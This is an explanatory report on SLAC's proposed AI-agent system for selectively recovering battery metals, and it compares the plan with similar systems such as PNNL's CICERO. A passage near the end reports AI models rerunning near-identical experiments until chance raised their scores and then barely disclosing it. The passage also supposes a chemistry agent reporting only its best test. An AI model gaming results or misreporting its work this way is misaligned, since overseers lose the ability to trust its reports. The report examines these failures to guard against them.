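The platform may also supply the language models. American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* describes a service that gives approved Phase I teams access to large language models, tools, and a basic program for building agents. SLAC has not said whether its team uses the service.

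### What is a chemical driver?

The "chemical drivers" in the project's title are probably the properties that make one metal bind, dissolve or precipitate while another does not, such as an ion's charge or how easily it gives up an electron.

Knowing why a recipe works is more useful than knowing only the recipe, because it gives a chemist a better idea of what to change when the recipe fails. For example, a recipe that calls for a certain extractant at pH 5 may fail when the next delivery of batteries contains more nickel.

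Researchers at the University of Illinois separated cobalt from nickel by electrodeposition, in which an electric current turns dissolved metal into a solid layer on an electrode. Xiao Su Group's *Sustainable electrochemical recycling of lithium-ion batteries published in Nature Communications* (2022) reports that they could change how strongly the process favored one metal over the other by adjusting the salt concentration and the surface of the electrode. They recovered both metals at high purity, even from commercially sourced NMC electrodes.

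Chloride helps explain this. Cobalt forms a negatively charged complex with four chloride ions, while nickel stays bound to water and keeps its positive charge. A charged coating on the electrode therefore affects the two metals differently.

### Ideas from geology and biochemistry

Eglash thinks one of the agents' main potential advantages is how broadly they can search. Neither Eglash nor Anderson gives an example of what a distant field could contribute, but cobalt-rich crusts on underwater mountains are one example of what geology might offer.

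Seawater contains more than a hundred times as much dissolved nickel as cobalt, yet these crusts often contain more cobalt than nickel. Manganese oxide in the crust causes much of the cobalt enrichment. Both metals stick to its surface as ions with a charge of +2. Cobalt can then give an electron to the manganese, which raises cobalt's charge to +3 and locks it into the mineral. Nickel gives up an electron much less readily and mostly stays at +2.

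The result depends on how easily each metal loses an electron, and this applies directly to battery waste. An agent that found this work might propose stirring manganese dioxide into a solution of cobalt and nickel and measuring how much of each metal sticks to the solid. Chemists could run that test in about a day.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would lead to a practical process. The crusts grow by only a few millimeters in a million years. Manganese that accepts electrons from cobalt can also dissolve, which would contaminate the solution with a third metal. Metallurgists already know well how to separate cobalt by oxidizing it, since some nickel refineries add strong oxidizers to precipitate cobalt in its +3 form. An agent could easily present this old refinery method as a discovery from geology, and the team would need a metallurgist to catch the mistake.

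Histidine, an amino acid found in proteins, could offer another way to separate the metals. It binds them through its nitrogen atoms, holding nickel more tightly than cobalt, and manganese much less tightly than either. But in strong acid, hydrogen ions attach to those nitrogen atoms and block the metals, so a recycler would have to neutralize the leachate first, as many plants already do before solvent extraction.

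### Searching documents

The agents could search the literature using retrieval, in which software splits papers into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts a question the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them.

The team has not confirmed that it will use retrieval, but one of its four named researchers, Nanda, has already helped to build a retrieval system. *SpectraQuery* (Vangara, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, an assistant that answers questions about battery cathodes. The other three named researchers did not co-write the paper.

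SpectraQuery draws on a database of measurements and a collection of 50 documents about batteries. The measurements come from a cathode that SLAC scientists scanned with a laser while it charged and discharged, recording 900 spectra at each of 114 moments. For each question, a language model writes a database query and a separate literature search, then combines the results into one answer.

Vangara and colleagues tested the system on 30 questions chosen by experts and used a second language model to grade the results. The grader rated about 80 percent of the database queries fully correct. It rated 97 percent of the answers fully supported by the retrieved evidence when the system used the 15 best passages, and 83 percent when the system used only five.

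The literature search was weaker. Experts picked the most relevant papers for each question, and on average the system's top five results included 60 percent of them. An answer can therefore be faithful to its sources and still leave out an important paper. The recycling agents would have to search far more than 50 documents, from several fields that often use different words for the same thing. But SpectraQuery used GPT-4 to plan its searches, and newer models may do better.

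### Calculating how strongly a metal binds

A second possible component is quantum-chemical calculation, which estimates a molecule's energy from the behavior of its electrons. Chemists could use it to compare how much energy cobalt and nickel each release when they leave water and bind to an extractant. This would let them screen many extractants before buying or making any.

The difference between the two metals' values matters more than either value alone. At room temperature, a difference of 5.7 kilojoules per mole makes one metal favor the extractant ten times as much as the other, which is a separation factor of 10. A factor of 900 needs about 17 kilojoules per mole.

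Calculations on metals like these are commonly off by 10 kilojoules per mole or more, which is enough to change the predicted separation factor more than fiftyfold. Some of the error cancels when chemists compare two similar complexes, but the calculations are still better for ranking extractants than for predicting the purity of a product.

Coinvestigator Frank Abild-Pedersen has long experience with related calculations. *AdsNet* (2026), a study of how molecules bind to metal surfaces, cites several works he coauthored, including a textbook on catalysis and a paper titled *Machine learning for computational heterogeneous catalysis*. Binding a metal ion in acid is a different problem, because the surrounding water and acid strongly affect the ion. But the approach of using calculated energies to choose what to test would still apply.

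An agent can leave such calculations to other programs. In *Autocata* (2026), a system for screening catalysts, a language model interprets the request and plans the work, while separate programs generate the structures and predict their energies. The language model makes no direct scientific predictions. This arrangement would make sense for the metals project too, since a language model can give a plausible-sounding binding energy without calculating it.

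### Choosing the next experiment

Retrieval and calculation can suggest a reagent, but the chemists still have to find the right conditions. Bayesian optimization is a way to find them with few experiments. A statistical model predicts the outcome of each untested condition from the results so far and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then chooses a condition to test next because its predicted result is good, its prediction is uncertain, or both.

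SLAC has not said that it will use the method. Other researchers have applied optimization to battery recycling. For example, Todorovic, Emami and colleagues (2025) pursue several recovery goals at once in *Data-Driven Framework to Boost Battery Recycling*.

An invented example shows one round. A chemist wants to precipitate cobalt and leave nickel in solution, and can vary the pH and the dose of reagent. A dose of 1 is the exact amount the reaction needs. The score is the percentage of the cobalt that precipitates minus the percentage of the nickel that does. The chemist has run three tests:

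| pH | Dose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 46 |

The statistical model here is a Gaussian process, a common choice for this method. Before any tests, it predicts a score of 40 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 20. It also assumes that similar conditions give similar scores. The correlation between two conditions is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them, and a step of one pH unit or half a dose counts as a distance of 1. Ignoring measurement error, the three results lead to these predictions for three untested conditions:

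| pH | Dose | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 48.5 | 11.9 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 48.3 | 14.8 | 77.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 17.1 | 80.7 |

A common rule is to pick the condition with the highest value in the last column. The program therefore recommends pH 5 and a dose of 1.5, even though that condition has the lowest predicted score of the three. It is the farthest from the earlier tests, so its actual score could exceed the prediction by the most.

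Suppose the chemist runs the test and gets a score of 62. The model then raises its prediction for the neighboring condition, pH 5 with a dose of 1.0, from 48.3 to 55.3, and lowers the standard deviation from 14.8 to 12.6. The next round starts from these new figures.

People still have to choose the score, and a poor choice can lead the program to the wrong result. A score of 62 could mean that 70 percent of the cobalt precipitated along with 8 percent of the nickel. With leachate from NMC811, which has eight nickel atoms for each cobalt atom, the solid would then contain almost as much nickel as cobalt. A chemist who cares about purity would need a different score or a minimum purity requirement.

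The method works best when the choices are numbers, such as pH, dose and temperature. Choosing among unfamiliar reagents is harder because the program needs a measure of how similar they are. Language models could help by proposing reagents and sensible ranges to test.

### Are several agents better than one?

SLAC has not explained why it wants several agents. Specialized agents can work at the same time, and each can focus on its own papers and tools. But a single agent can provide the breadth that Eglash values by searching biochemistry and then geology.

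Some apparent gains from adding agents may come from using more computing power. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with several kinds of teams on tasks that require combining several facts, allowing both the same amount of text for reasoning. Across three families of models, the single agents consistently matched or beat the teams. The paper attributes this to agents losing information when they pass messages to one another.

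This result is relevant because combining facts from several papers is close to what the metals project needs. It does not settle the question, because the tests did not include laboratory results or chemistry software, and SLAC does not have to limit its team to a single agent's budget. The amount of text the team uses still matters, however. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) measures text use along with accuracy because teams with similar accuracy can use different amounts of text. SLAC could learn what its team adds by giving one agent the same tools and budget, but it has announced comparisons only with conventional methods.

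Teams can also be worse at checking their work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same software tasks, all using Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance.

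The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

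Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to agents staying within their assigned parts of the job. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice the harm it would cause, and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a shared safety document. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

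These were tests of how agents balance safety against cost, and the results may not carry over to chemistry or to other companies' models. But a recycling process could fail in a similar way. One agent might propose leaching with a large excess of acid, and another an extractant that works only at pH 5. Each step could be sound on its own, while nobody adds up the base needed to raise the pH between them or the salt waste it creates.

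SLAC's researchers could catch such a mistake when they choose the experiments, and a laboratory test would expose many others. The findings suggest making one agent or person explicitly responsible for the whole process. Stanford describes something closer to this in another Genesis project, on fractures in underground rock, where agents will check results against the laws of physics and flag uncertainties for human experts. Its summary of the metals project does not mention a checking role.

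### What the team has not disclosed

Four missing details make it hard to judge the design:

- **The AI models.** The team has not named the language models or said whether it will adapt them for chemistry. Models differ in how well they read papers and how often they invent facts.
- **The number of agents.** GovCIO mentions literature searching and developing hypotheses as roles, but neither SLAC nor GovCIO gives a full list. A team of three agents would be much easier to supervise than a team of thirty.
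- **The battery feedstock.** The agents need to know what is in the waste, including its impurities, before they can propose a useful separation.
- **The number of experiments.** Maniyanganam has said only that the number will be limited. Twenty experiments would leave room to explore only a few reagents and conditions, while two hundred might be enough for an ordinary search without AI.

The team will need to record at least some of this if it wants others to reuse its agents. DOE warns funded teams in its guidance that completing a demonstration does not make an agent ready for reuse. The agent should also have an owner, a version number, documented permissions and known limitations, and evidence from an evaluation.

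## What have similar AI systems achieved in the laboratory?

Researchers at PNNL have completed the work closest to SLAC's plan. They used a team of AI agents called CICERO to recover magnesium, samarium and other metals from oilfield water and dissolved magnets, and the best products were more than 99 percent pure. But they did not test CICERO on batteries or compare it with a conventional search, so it is unknown whether it outperforms an experienced chemist. Most of the battery studies described below predict how much metal will dissolve, which is the easier part of the problem.

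### How CICERO works

CICERO (Computer Intelligence for Critical Element Recovery and Optimization) runs on SciLink, a library of AI agents that PNNL developed for materials research. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025) describes SciLink's early agents, which analyze laboratory measurements, check whether the findings are new, and suggest the next experiment or simulation. For CICERO, Ritchhart and colleagues added one agent that plans experiments and another that uses Bayesian optimization to improve them.

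The work has six steps:

1. Diagnose: a mass spectrometer measures how much of each element the feedstock contains.
2. Evaluate: the planning agent decides which metal is most worth recovering, based on its concentration, market value, importance to U.S. supply and likely purity.
3. Hypothesize: the planning agent proposes one or more ways to recover that metal.
4. Experiment: the planning agent turns a proposal into 96 small experiments and writes the program for a robot, which mixes the chemicals in a plastic plate with 96 wells.
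5. Process the data: a script converts the mass spectrometer's readings into the composition of each product.
6. Refine: if the purity or yield is too low, the agents propose another batch.

The planning agent retrieves information from two collections, one of scientific papers and reports and the other of computer code and its documentation. It also logs its plans, code, results and any human feedback. SLAC could keep a similar log of the proposals that its chemists reject.

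SciLink's optimization agent can change its rule for choosing the next experiment as results come in, whereas in ordinary Bayesian optimization a researcher sets that rule in advance. The agent inspects plots of the model's predictions and may, for example, stop exploring uncertain conditions and concentrate on promising ones.

All the agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Ritchhart and colleagues designed CICERO to work with other language models and expect it to improve as those models do.

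### What people did

Maxim Ziatdinov, one of CICERO's developers, told PNNL (2026) that robots provide automation while AI provides autonomy in making decisions. CICERO has some of both, but people made the most important chemical decision, the type of process, before it started. The prompts, which Ritchhart and colleagues published in a supplement, asked for a simple process "like precipitation" that used only cheap, common chemicals. The agent therefore chose among precipitation recipes, a much narrower search than the one SLAC has in mind.

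The prompts also limited the volume and concentration of the solutions, and had the agent estimate how much acid or base to add instead of measuring the pH. Estimating works in a small well, but it would be risky in solvent extraction, where a shift of one pH unit can change a metal's distribution ratio a hundredfold.

Once the work began, people mostly fixed practical mistakes. They corrected the maximum concentration of one reagent, added a trash bin to the robot's program and set the robot to use smaller pipette tips for small volumes. They also carried the plates between the robot, a centrifuge and the mass spectrometer.

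In one case, the researchers also chose the goal. After CICERO had separated a group of rare earths from iron, they asked it to separate two of the rare earths from each other. Later in the paper, they present this as an example of the agent finding a more valuable target, which gives CICERO too much credit.

### Results by feedstock

Ritchhart and colleagues calculate purity as the target metal's share of all the metal atoms in the product, leaving out oxygen, carbonate and water.

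| Feedstock | Target | Reagents | Purity | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oilfield water | Magnesium | Sodium hydroxide | 99.4% | 86% |
| Samarium-cobalt magnets, batch 1 | Samarium | Sodium bicarbonate and sodium hydroxide | 85.0% | Not stated |
| Samarium-cobalt magnets, batch 2 | Samarium | Same | 89% or more in the best 15% of wells | 92% to over 99% |
| Neodymium-iron-boron magnets | Neodymium and praseodymium together | Sodium oxalate | Over 99% | 93% |

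The magnesium tests used water from oil and gas wells in Oklahoma, which contained about seven times as much calcium as magnesium by weight. CICERO's agent proposed adding sodium hydroxide to precipitate the magnesium, because magnesium hydroxide is much less soluble than calcium hydroxide. The best result came from adding 3.4 units of sodium hydroxide for each magnesium ion, although the reaction needs only two. With too much sodium hydroxide, the calcium precipitated as well, and magnesium's share of the metal in the solid fell to 41 percent.

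The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 milliliters of the water and recovered about 0.11 grams of solid at 98.7 percent purity. They also report a similar yield, but 20 milliliters of the water contains only enough magnesium to make about 0.09 grams of magnesium hydroxide. The solid probably still held some water, so its weight cannot confirm the yield.

The first batch raised samarium from 21.9 percent of the metal in solution to 85.0 percent of the metal in the solid. The enrichment factor is the ratio of target metal to other metals in the product, divided by the same ratio in the feedstock. It allows comparison between separations that start from different mixtures. For samarium it is (85.0/15.0) ÷ (21.9/78.1), or about 20. Ritchhart and colleagues give 22.8 and call it a separation factor, but that term has a different meaning in solvent extraction.

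For the second batch, the optimization agent suggested a narrower range of conditions. The best 15 percent of wells in that batch reached a purity of at least 89 percent, compared with at least about 40 percent in the first.

This improvement is smaller than it looks. The prompt for the first batch called for a wide range that could include conditions where the recovery failed, since failures are informative, so many first-batch wells were bound to be poor. The best purity rose by much less, from 85.0 percent to at least 89 percent. A chemist looking at the first plate might have chosen a similar range for the second, but the researchers did not test this.

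To recover neodymium and praseodymium, the agent tried sodium hydroxide and sodium oxalate separately. Oxalate worked well, precipitating the rare earths and leaving most of the iron in solution. Hydroxide was selective only at low doses, where the yield was just 26 percent.

Ritchhart and colleagues report an enrichment factor of about 200 over iron. Given the concentrations in their leachate, this factor implies a purity of about 97 percent by number of atoms, or 99 percent by mass. The figure of over 99 percent may therefore come from the best wells or be a share by mass.

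Separating neodymium from praseodymium was much harder. The best enrichment factor was 1.35, which would raise neodymium from about 80 to 84 percent of the pair, and it came at low oxalate doses, where the yield was low. Ritchhart and colleagues call the factor competitive for a single round, since the two elements are neighbors in the periodic table and known to be hard to separate.

Cobalt and nickel are also neighbors in the periodic table. With a separation factor of 1.35, an equal mixture of the two would give a product only 57 percent cobalt. The right extractant separates them far better, but CICERO's prompts ruled out solvent extraction. Oxalate, CICERO's best reagent for magnets, would not help much either, because it forms poorly soluble solids with both metals.

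### Were these real industrial wastes?

Of the three feedstocks in PNNL's *AI Speeds Selective and High-Yield Recovery of Critical Minerals from Industrial Waste* (2026), only the oilfield water was actual waste. According to the supplement, the researchers bought the magnets from retailers, although the paper describes them as spent. They heated the magnets to remove their magnetism, ground them up and stirred the powder in sulfuric acid for three days. Magnets from old motors or hard drives would come with glue, steel and other parts.

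The same problem could arise at SLAC. A recipe that works on purchased NMC powder may fail on black mass.

People also chose how to dissolve the magnets, and CICERO optimized only what came afterward. For the samarium-cobalt magnets, they used almost 10 grams of sulfuric acid per gram of magnet. Heavy chemical use is one of the problems SLAC wants to solve, so its agents would also need to consider the leaching step.

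### Was CICERO faster than ordinary research?

Elias Nakouzi, who led the PNNL team, says that finding a way to isolate one element from such a mixture can take months or years, and that CICERO cut this to days. Ritchhart and colleagues describe about three days of nearly autonomous work. Neither their paper nor its supplement includes a conventional baseline, so the figure of months or years is an estimate.

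The published paper compares two of the products with those of earlier precipitation studies. The magnesium had similar purity and yield, even though the process skipped the usual first step of removing calcium. The samarium results were a few percentage points better. These comparisons help in judging the recipes, but they can't be used to estimate how long a chemist would have taken to find them.

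Much of the speed may have come from the robot. CICERO used five batches, or about 480 wells if every plate was full. A chemist with the same robot could have tested a grid of reagent doses just as quickly. To measure what the agents added, the researchers would have needed to compare CICERO with a chemist who had the same robot, feedstock and number of plates.

The familiar chemistry also helped. Industry has long precipitated magnesium from seawater as a hydroxide, and rare-earth refiners routinely use oxalate. Ritchhart and colleagues say they wanted to optimize known reactions rather than discover new ones. That goal suits a recycler, who needs a recipe that works on the next delivery, original or not. But it makes CICERO's results weak evidence for SLAC's hope of finding new approaches in distant fields.

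According to PNNL's *Critical Materials Separations Laboratory*, PNNL also plans to use the laboratory that runs CICERO for electrochemical, magnetic and biomolecular separations.

### Predicting how battery metals dissolve

Machine-learning studies of battery recycling have mostly dealt with leaching, because it has the most published data. Nogueira, Sosa and colleagues (2025), in *An applied machine learning framework for waste lithium-ion battery leaching*, collected 913 results, 718 from 22 published articles and the rest from unpublished work by their research consortium. Each result lists the cathode's composition, the acid and its concentration, the amount of peroxide, the temperature, the time and the ratio of powder to liquid. It also gives the shares of lithium, nickel, manganese and cobalt that dissolved.

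Their best model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on the differences between pairs of experiments instead of on single experiments, which turned 776 training results into about 600,000 pairs. Using pairs also let them estimate the model's uncertainty by comparing the separate predictions it makes from each known experiment.

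On 137 results that the researchers had held back, the predictions were off by an average of 5.1 percentage points. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers chose these results at random, so the training data probably included other results from the same articles. The average error also varied with the cathode, from 2.8 points for NMC811 to 10.2 for NMC622.

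A laboratory experiment gave the model a harder test. Nogueira and colleagues leached NMC111 powder with six acids, four of which were missing from the training data. The predictions for nickel and cobalt were reasonable for most of the acids, including two of an unfamiliar type, methanesulfonic and phosphoric acid. But there were three kinds of failure:

- **Manganese.** The model predicted too much dissolved manganese for every acid except hydrochloric. One likely reason is that manganese can dissolve and then form a new solid, and another is that the training data contained few low manganese yields.
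- **Oxalic acid.** The model overestimated the nickel and cobalt in solution, probably because both metals form poorly soluble oxalates.
- **Glycine.** This amino acid behaved very differently from the acids in the training data. The model took it to be fairly strong, but the solution had a pH of 6.2 and dissolved little metal.

If SLAC's agents rely on such predictions, an overestimate will lead chemists to waste an experiment but also discover the mistake, while an underestimate can go unnoticed because nobody tests the reagent. The glycine result is a particular concern because the project's researchers are looking to biochemistry for ideas, and predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar chemistry.

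More data may not be enough to make such models accurate. Nogueira and colleagues criticize an earlier model by Niu and colleagues, which used 17,588 data points on 25 acids, for describing each acid's chemistry by a single number. That number, the first dissociation constant, measures how readily the acid gives up its first hydrogen ion. Their own model uses many more properties, but adding them reduced the average error on the held-back data only from 5.7 to 5.1 points.

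The model also gives limited insight into why metals dissolve. As a check, Nogueira and colleagues used its predictions to calculate activation energies, which measure how strongly a reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. They consider the results consistent with published values, but for nickel the model gave 32 kilojoules per mole and the only published value they list is 101. The published values for cobalt range from 28 to 100, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence. A model can therefore predict yields fairly well without identifying what SLAC calls chemical drivers.

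The most practical result came from Nogueira and colleagues, who compared six acids under the same conditions and included the cost of each acid and the environmental impact of making it. Organic acids such as citric and lactic acid cost more than hydrochloric and sulfuric acid and had larger impacts in every category, despite their reputation for being greener. The comparison left out wastewater treatment and the chlorine gas that hydrochloric acid can release. Even so, it shows why an agent should calculate costs and environmental impacts rather than repeat assumptions from papers about which reagents are "green".

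None of this work covered the impurities in black mass. Nogueira and colleagues write that copper and aluminum still need to be studied, because both affect leaching.

Conventional statistics can also narrow down leaching conditions. *Chelating extraction of critical metals from cathode* (2025) describes leaching cathodes from spent lithium-titanate batteries with EDTA, a molecule that wraps around metal ions. The researchers used an orthogonal array, a short list of experiments that varies several settings in a balanced way. They chose the best conditions with signal-to-noise calculations, which favor results that are both high and consistent. This method needs no AI, so it could serve as a baseline for SLAC's agents.

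### Finding better extractants

AI-assisted work on solvent extraction is further from what SLAC needs. *Ligand Design for REE Recovery Using Artificial Intelligence* reviews the design of molecules that bind rare earths, including extractants. A method for designing these extractants might also work for cobalt and nickel, but the rare-earth data would be of limited use.

Automation can help supply the missing data. Ames National Laboratory's *Autonomous titration system fully operational* describes a machine that measures how acidic an extractant is when water and an organic liquid are both present. This acidity helps determine the pH at which extractants such as D2EHPA and Cyanex 272 work. The machine works without human help and is more than 10 times as fast as manual titration, in which a chemist adds acid or base in small steps and records the change. It costs about a tenth as much as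 a commercial automatic titrator.

This is a comparison with conventional practice, which CICERO lacks. But it covers only one measurement, and a chemist would still have to find out how well the extractant separates cobalt from nickel.

### The A-Lab dispute

AI-run laboratories can also misinterpret their results. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, had produced 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Soon afterward, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, described "very serious problems" with their paper, according to Chemistry World. Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton University, then proposed that she and Palgrave analyze it together.

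Critics questioned whether A-Lab had made the reported compounds and whether those compounds were new. A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Similar crystals can produce nearly the same pattern, so software can match a pattern to the wrong compound. Gerbrand Ceder, whose group ran the project, defended the work but conceded that a person could analyze the patterns better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

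Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later analyzed the patterns again by hand. In *Author Correction*, they confirmed 36 of 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one more compound, which the team had included in the training data by mistake. If that compound no longer counts as an attempt, the success rate falls to 63 percent.

In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues explained that they had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. A-Lab had made most of its targets, but the corrected paper no longer supports the claim that it discovered dozens of materials.

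SLAC is less likely to make the first kind of mistake, because purity depends on which elements are in a product, and chemists can measure those directly without identifying a crystal. It runs a bigger risk of wrongly claiming that a result is new.

AI agents may also exaggerate their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that two models that were asked to invent a better way to train AI reran nearly identical experiments until chance improved their scores. The models disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups.

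A chemistry agent could do something similar by repeating a test and reporting only the best result. When CICERO's robot repeated a magnesium experiment 12 times, the measured concentrations typically had a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.6 percent. With that much variation, the highest of 12 identical tests would on average be about 6 to 12 percent too high. SLAC can guard against this by recording every test and having a person repeat the best ones.

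### What carries over to SLAC's project?

CICERO's results suggest that the first half of SLAC's cycle is realistic. Its agents read the literature and planned 96 experiments within a day, using a language model that is now outdated. If each SLAC cycle lasts about ten weeks, planning should take very little of that time.

The 80 percent purity target also looks achievable, at least for metals that differ enough chemically. CICERO exceeded 80 percent in its first batch with all three feedstocks, but the metals it separated, such as samarium and cobalt, have quite different chemistry. Neither CICERO nor the leaching models were tested on separating cobalt, nickel and manganese from one another, and none of the tests used leachate from industrial black mass.

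SLAC also expects its agents to learn more from failure than CICERO did. CICERO could change a dose or adjust the pH after a batch, but it did not automatically go back and choose a different metal or hypothesis. Ritchhart and colleagues want to add this ability because a bad first idea could otherwise confine the search to poor conditions.

The biggest untested claim is that agents can reduce the number of experiments. CICERO saved time by running 96 experiments at once, while SLAC's researchers plan to run only a limited number. If they run 20 per cycle for four cycles, they will have 80 results, fewer than CICERO got from a single plate. The agents would have to choose each experiment much more carefully than CICERO did.

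## What would 80 percent purity show, and what would a fair comparison need?

The 80 percent target could be trivial or difficult, depending on the metal and the feedstock. Nickel already makes up 80 percent of the three target metals in NMC811, while getting cobalt to 80 percent purity from the same powder would need a highly selective process. To find out whether the AI agents helped, SLAC would have to compare them with skilled researchers who have the same resources, because even a difficult separation would not show that the agents made a difference.

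### Eighty percent of what?

Anderson gives the target as a percentage without saying what it measures. If it means the metal's share of the product's mass, the team would have to produce the metal itself, because most ordinary products could never reach 80 percent. Pure nickel sulfate crystals, which contain six water molecules for each nickel atom, are only about 22 percent nickel by mass. Pure nickel oxide (NiO) and cobalt oxide (CoO) are each about 79 percent metal.

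SLAC more likely means the target's share of all the metal in the product, which is how CICERO's developers calculated purity. SLAC would still have to say whether it measures that share by mass or by moles (number of atoms). The choice hardly matters among nickel, cobalt and manganese, whose atoms weigh nearly the same, but it matters a lot if lithium is present. A product with four cobalt atoms for each lithium atom is 80 percent cobalt by moles but 97 percent by mass.

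The result also depends on which impurities the team counts. Suppose that out of every 100 metal atoms in a product, 70 are cobalt, 10 nickel, 10 lithium and 10 copper. The product is 70 percent cobalt and misses the 80 percent target. If the team counted only nickel, manganese and cobalt, the figure would be 87.5 percent.

Finally, SLAC's phrase "target metals" could refer to the three metals together. If so, the mixed hydroxide that Misleh and colleagues made from NMC111 would already exceed the target. The word "selective" in the project's title makes this reading unlikely.

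### How far is 80 percent from battery grade?

Makers of new cathodes usually buy the metals as sulfates. The battery recycler Primobius specifies that its products contain at least 22.0 percent nickel by mass (*Nickel sulphate*) or 20.5 percent cobalt (*Cobalt sulphate*). Metal Bulletin's *PRICING NOTICE* uses the same cobalt minimum for the Chinese market price. These figures are far below SLAC's target because they count water and sulfate as part of the product. Even perfectly pure crystals would contain only 22.3 percent nickel or 21.0 percent cobalt.

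Separate limits on other metals show how clean the salts are. Sigma-Aldrich's *Nickel(II) sulfate hexahydrate* lists a battery-grade salt with no more than 1,000 parts per million of metal impurities, or 0.1 percent. Each 100 grams of crystals contains about 22.3 grams of nickel and at most 0.1 grams of other metals, a ratio of about 223 to 1. At 80 percent purity the ratio is 4 to 1, so SLAC's product could contain about 56 times as much impurity per gram of nickel.

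Limits on individual metals can be much stricter. Sigma-Aldrich allows its battery-grade cobalt sulfate to contain at most 10 parts per million each of iron, copper, aluminum and several other elements, and at most 30 parts per million of sodium.

China has official standards for all three salts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Nickel sulfate for battery materials* (2021) has manufacturers test for ten other metals, including cobalt and manganese. The same ministry's *Manganese sulfate for battery materials* (2015) also covers ten other metals, including nickel and cobalt. Under its *Cobalt sulfate for battery materials* (2021), a batch that fails any limit gets a second test on twice as many packages. If the batch fails any limit in the second test, the manufacturer must reject all of it, and a batch can be up to 40 metric tons.

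A single purity figure also doesn't show what the impurities are. A product with 80 percent nickel, 10 percent manganese and 10 percent cobalt has the right proportions for new NMC811. One with 80 percent nickel and 20 percent copper has the same purity but would need more refining before it could be used to make NMC811.

### How much does the feedstock matter?

At 80 percent purity, the product has a 4 to 1 ratio of target metal to other metals, so the enrichment factor needed depends on the ratio in the feedstock. Counting only nickel, manganese and cobalt, by moles, three cases show how much the task varies:

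- **Nickel from NMC811.** The ratio in the feedstock is 8 to 2, which is already 4 to 1. The required factor is 1, so the target needs no separation.
- **Cobalt from NMC811.** The ratio starts at 1 to 9. The required factor is 4 ÷ (1/9), or 36.
- **Cobalt from NMC111.** The ratio starts at 1 to 2. The required factor is 4 ÷ (1/2), or 8.

The same calculation gives the factor for each metal in four common cathodes:

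| Cathode | Nickel | Manganese | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMC111 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| NMC532 | 4 | 9.3 | 16 |
| NMC622 | 2.7 | 16 | 16 |
| NMC811 | 1 | 36 | 36 |

A chemist could meet the nickel target by dissolving NMC811 and adding enough base to precipitate the nickel, manganese and cobalt together. Most of the lithium would stay in solution, so the product might still meet the target even if the team counted lithium as an impurity.

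A process with the same selectivity can reach 80 percent purity with one feedstock and fall short with another. CICERO's first samarium batch had an enrichment factor of about 20. A process with that factor for cobalt would yield a product that is 91 percent pure from NMC111 but only 69 percent pure from NMC811.

The required enrichment factor also depends on which batteries are mixed in the black mass. Many phone batteries have cathodes of lithium cobalt oxide, which contains no nickel or manganese. If half the cathode material by moles were lithium cobalt oxide and half NMC811, cobalt would make up 55 percent of the three metals, and the required factor would fall from 36 to 3.3. SLAC could avoid this ambiguity by publishing the feedstock's composition and the enrichment factor with each purity figure.

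### High purity with almost no metal

The enrichment factor is also equal to the share of the target metal that a process recovers, divided by the share of the other metals that comes with it. A factor of 36 therefore allows very different yields. These invented results all start from a kilogram of NMC811, which contains about 60 grams of cobalt:

| Share of cobalt recovered | Share of nickel and manganese recovered | Cobalt purity | Cobalt obtained |
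|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 80% | 54 g |
| 36% | 1% | 80% | 22 g |
| 0.36% | 0.01% | 80% | 0.2 g |

All three results meet SLAC's target, but the last recovers less than 1 percent of the cobalt. A target such as "80 percent purity with at least 90 percent yield" would rule out the last two.

### Why aim for only 80 percent?

A modest target is defensible because the nine-month project mainly tests a way of finding separations. If the agents can find a promising one quickly, chemists can improve the product later.

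Repeating a selective step can raise purity quickly. Suppose a process with an enrichment factor of 36 takes cobalt from 10 to 80 percent. If a second pass worked equally well, the ratio of cobalt to other metals would rise from 4 to 1 to 144 to 1, a purity of 99.3 percent. But each pass loses some cobalt. With 90 percent recovery per pass, the chemists would keep 81 percent of the cobalt after two passes, or more if they returned the leftovers to the start. The second pass might also work less well because it would start with a different mixture.

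Recyclers already make impure intermediate products. The International Energy Agency's *Crude Nickel Cobalt Hydroxide standard* (2025) describes a Chinese standard for nickel-cobalt hydroxide that plants produce from battery waste by leaching, removing impurities and precipitating the metals. Other plants can turn the hydroxide into purer salts or new cathode materials.

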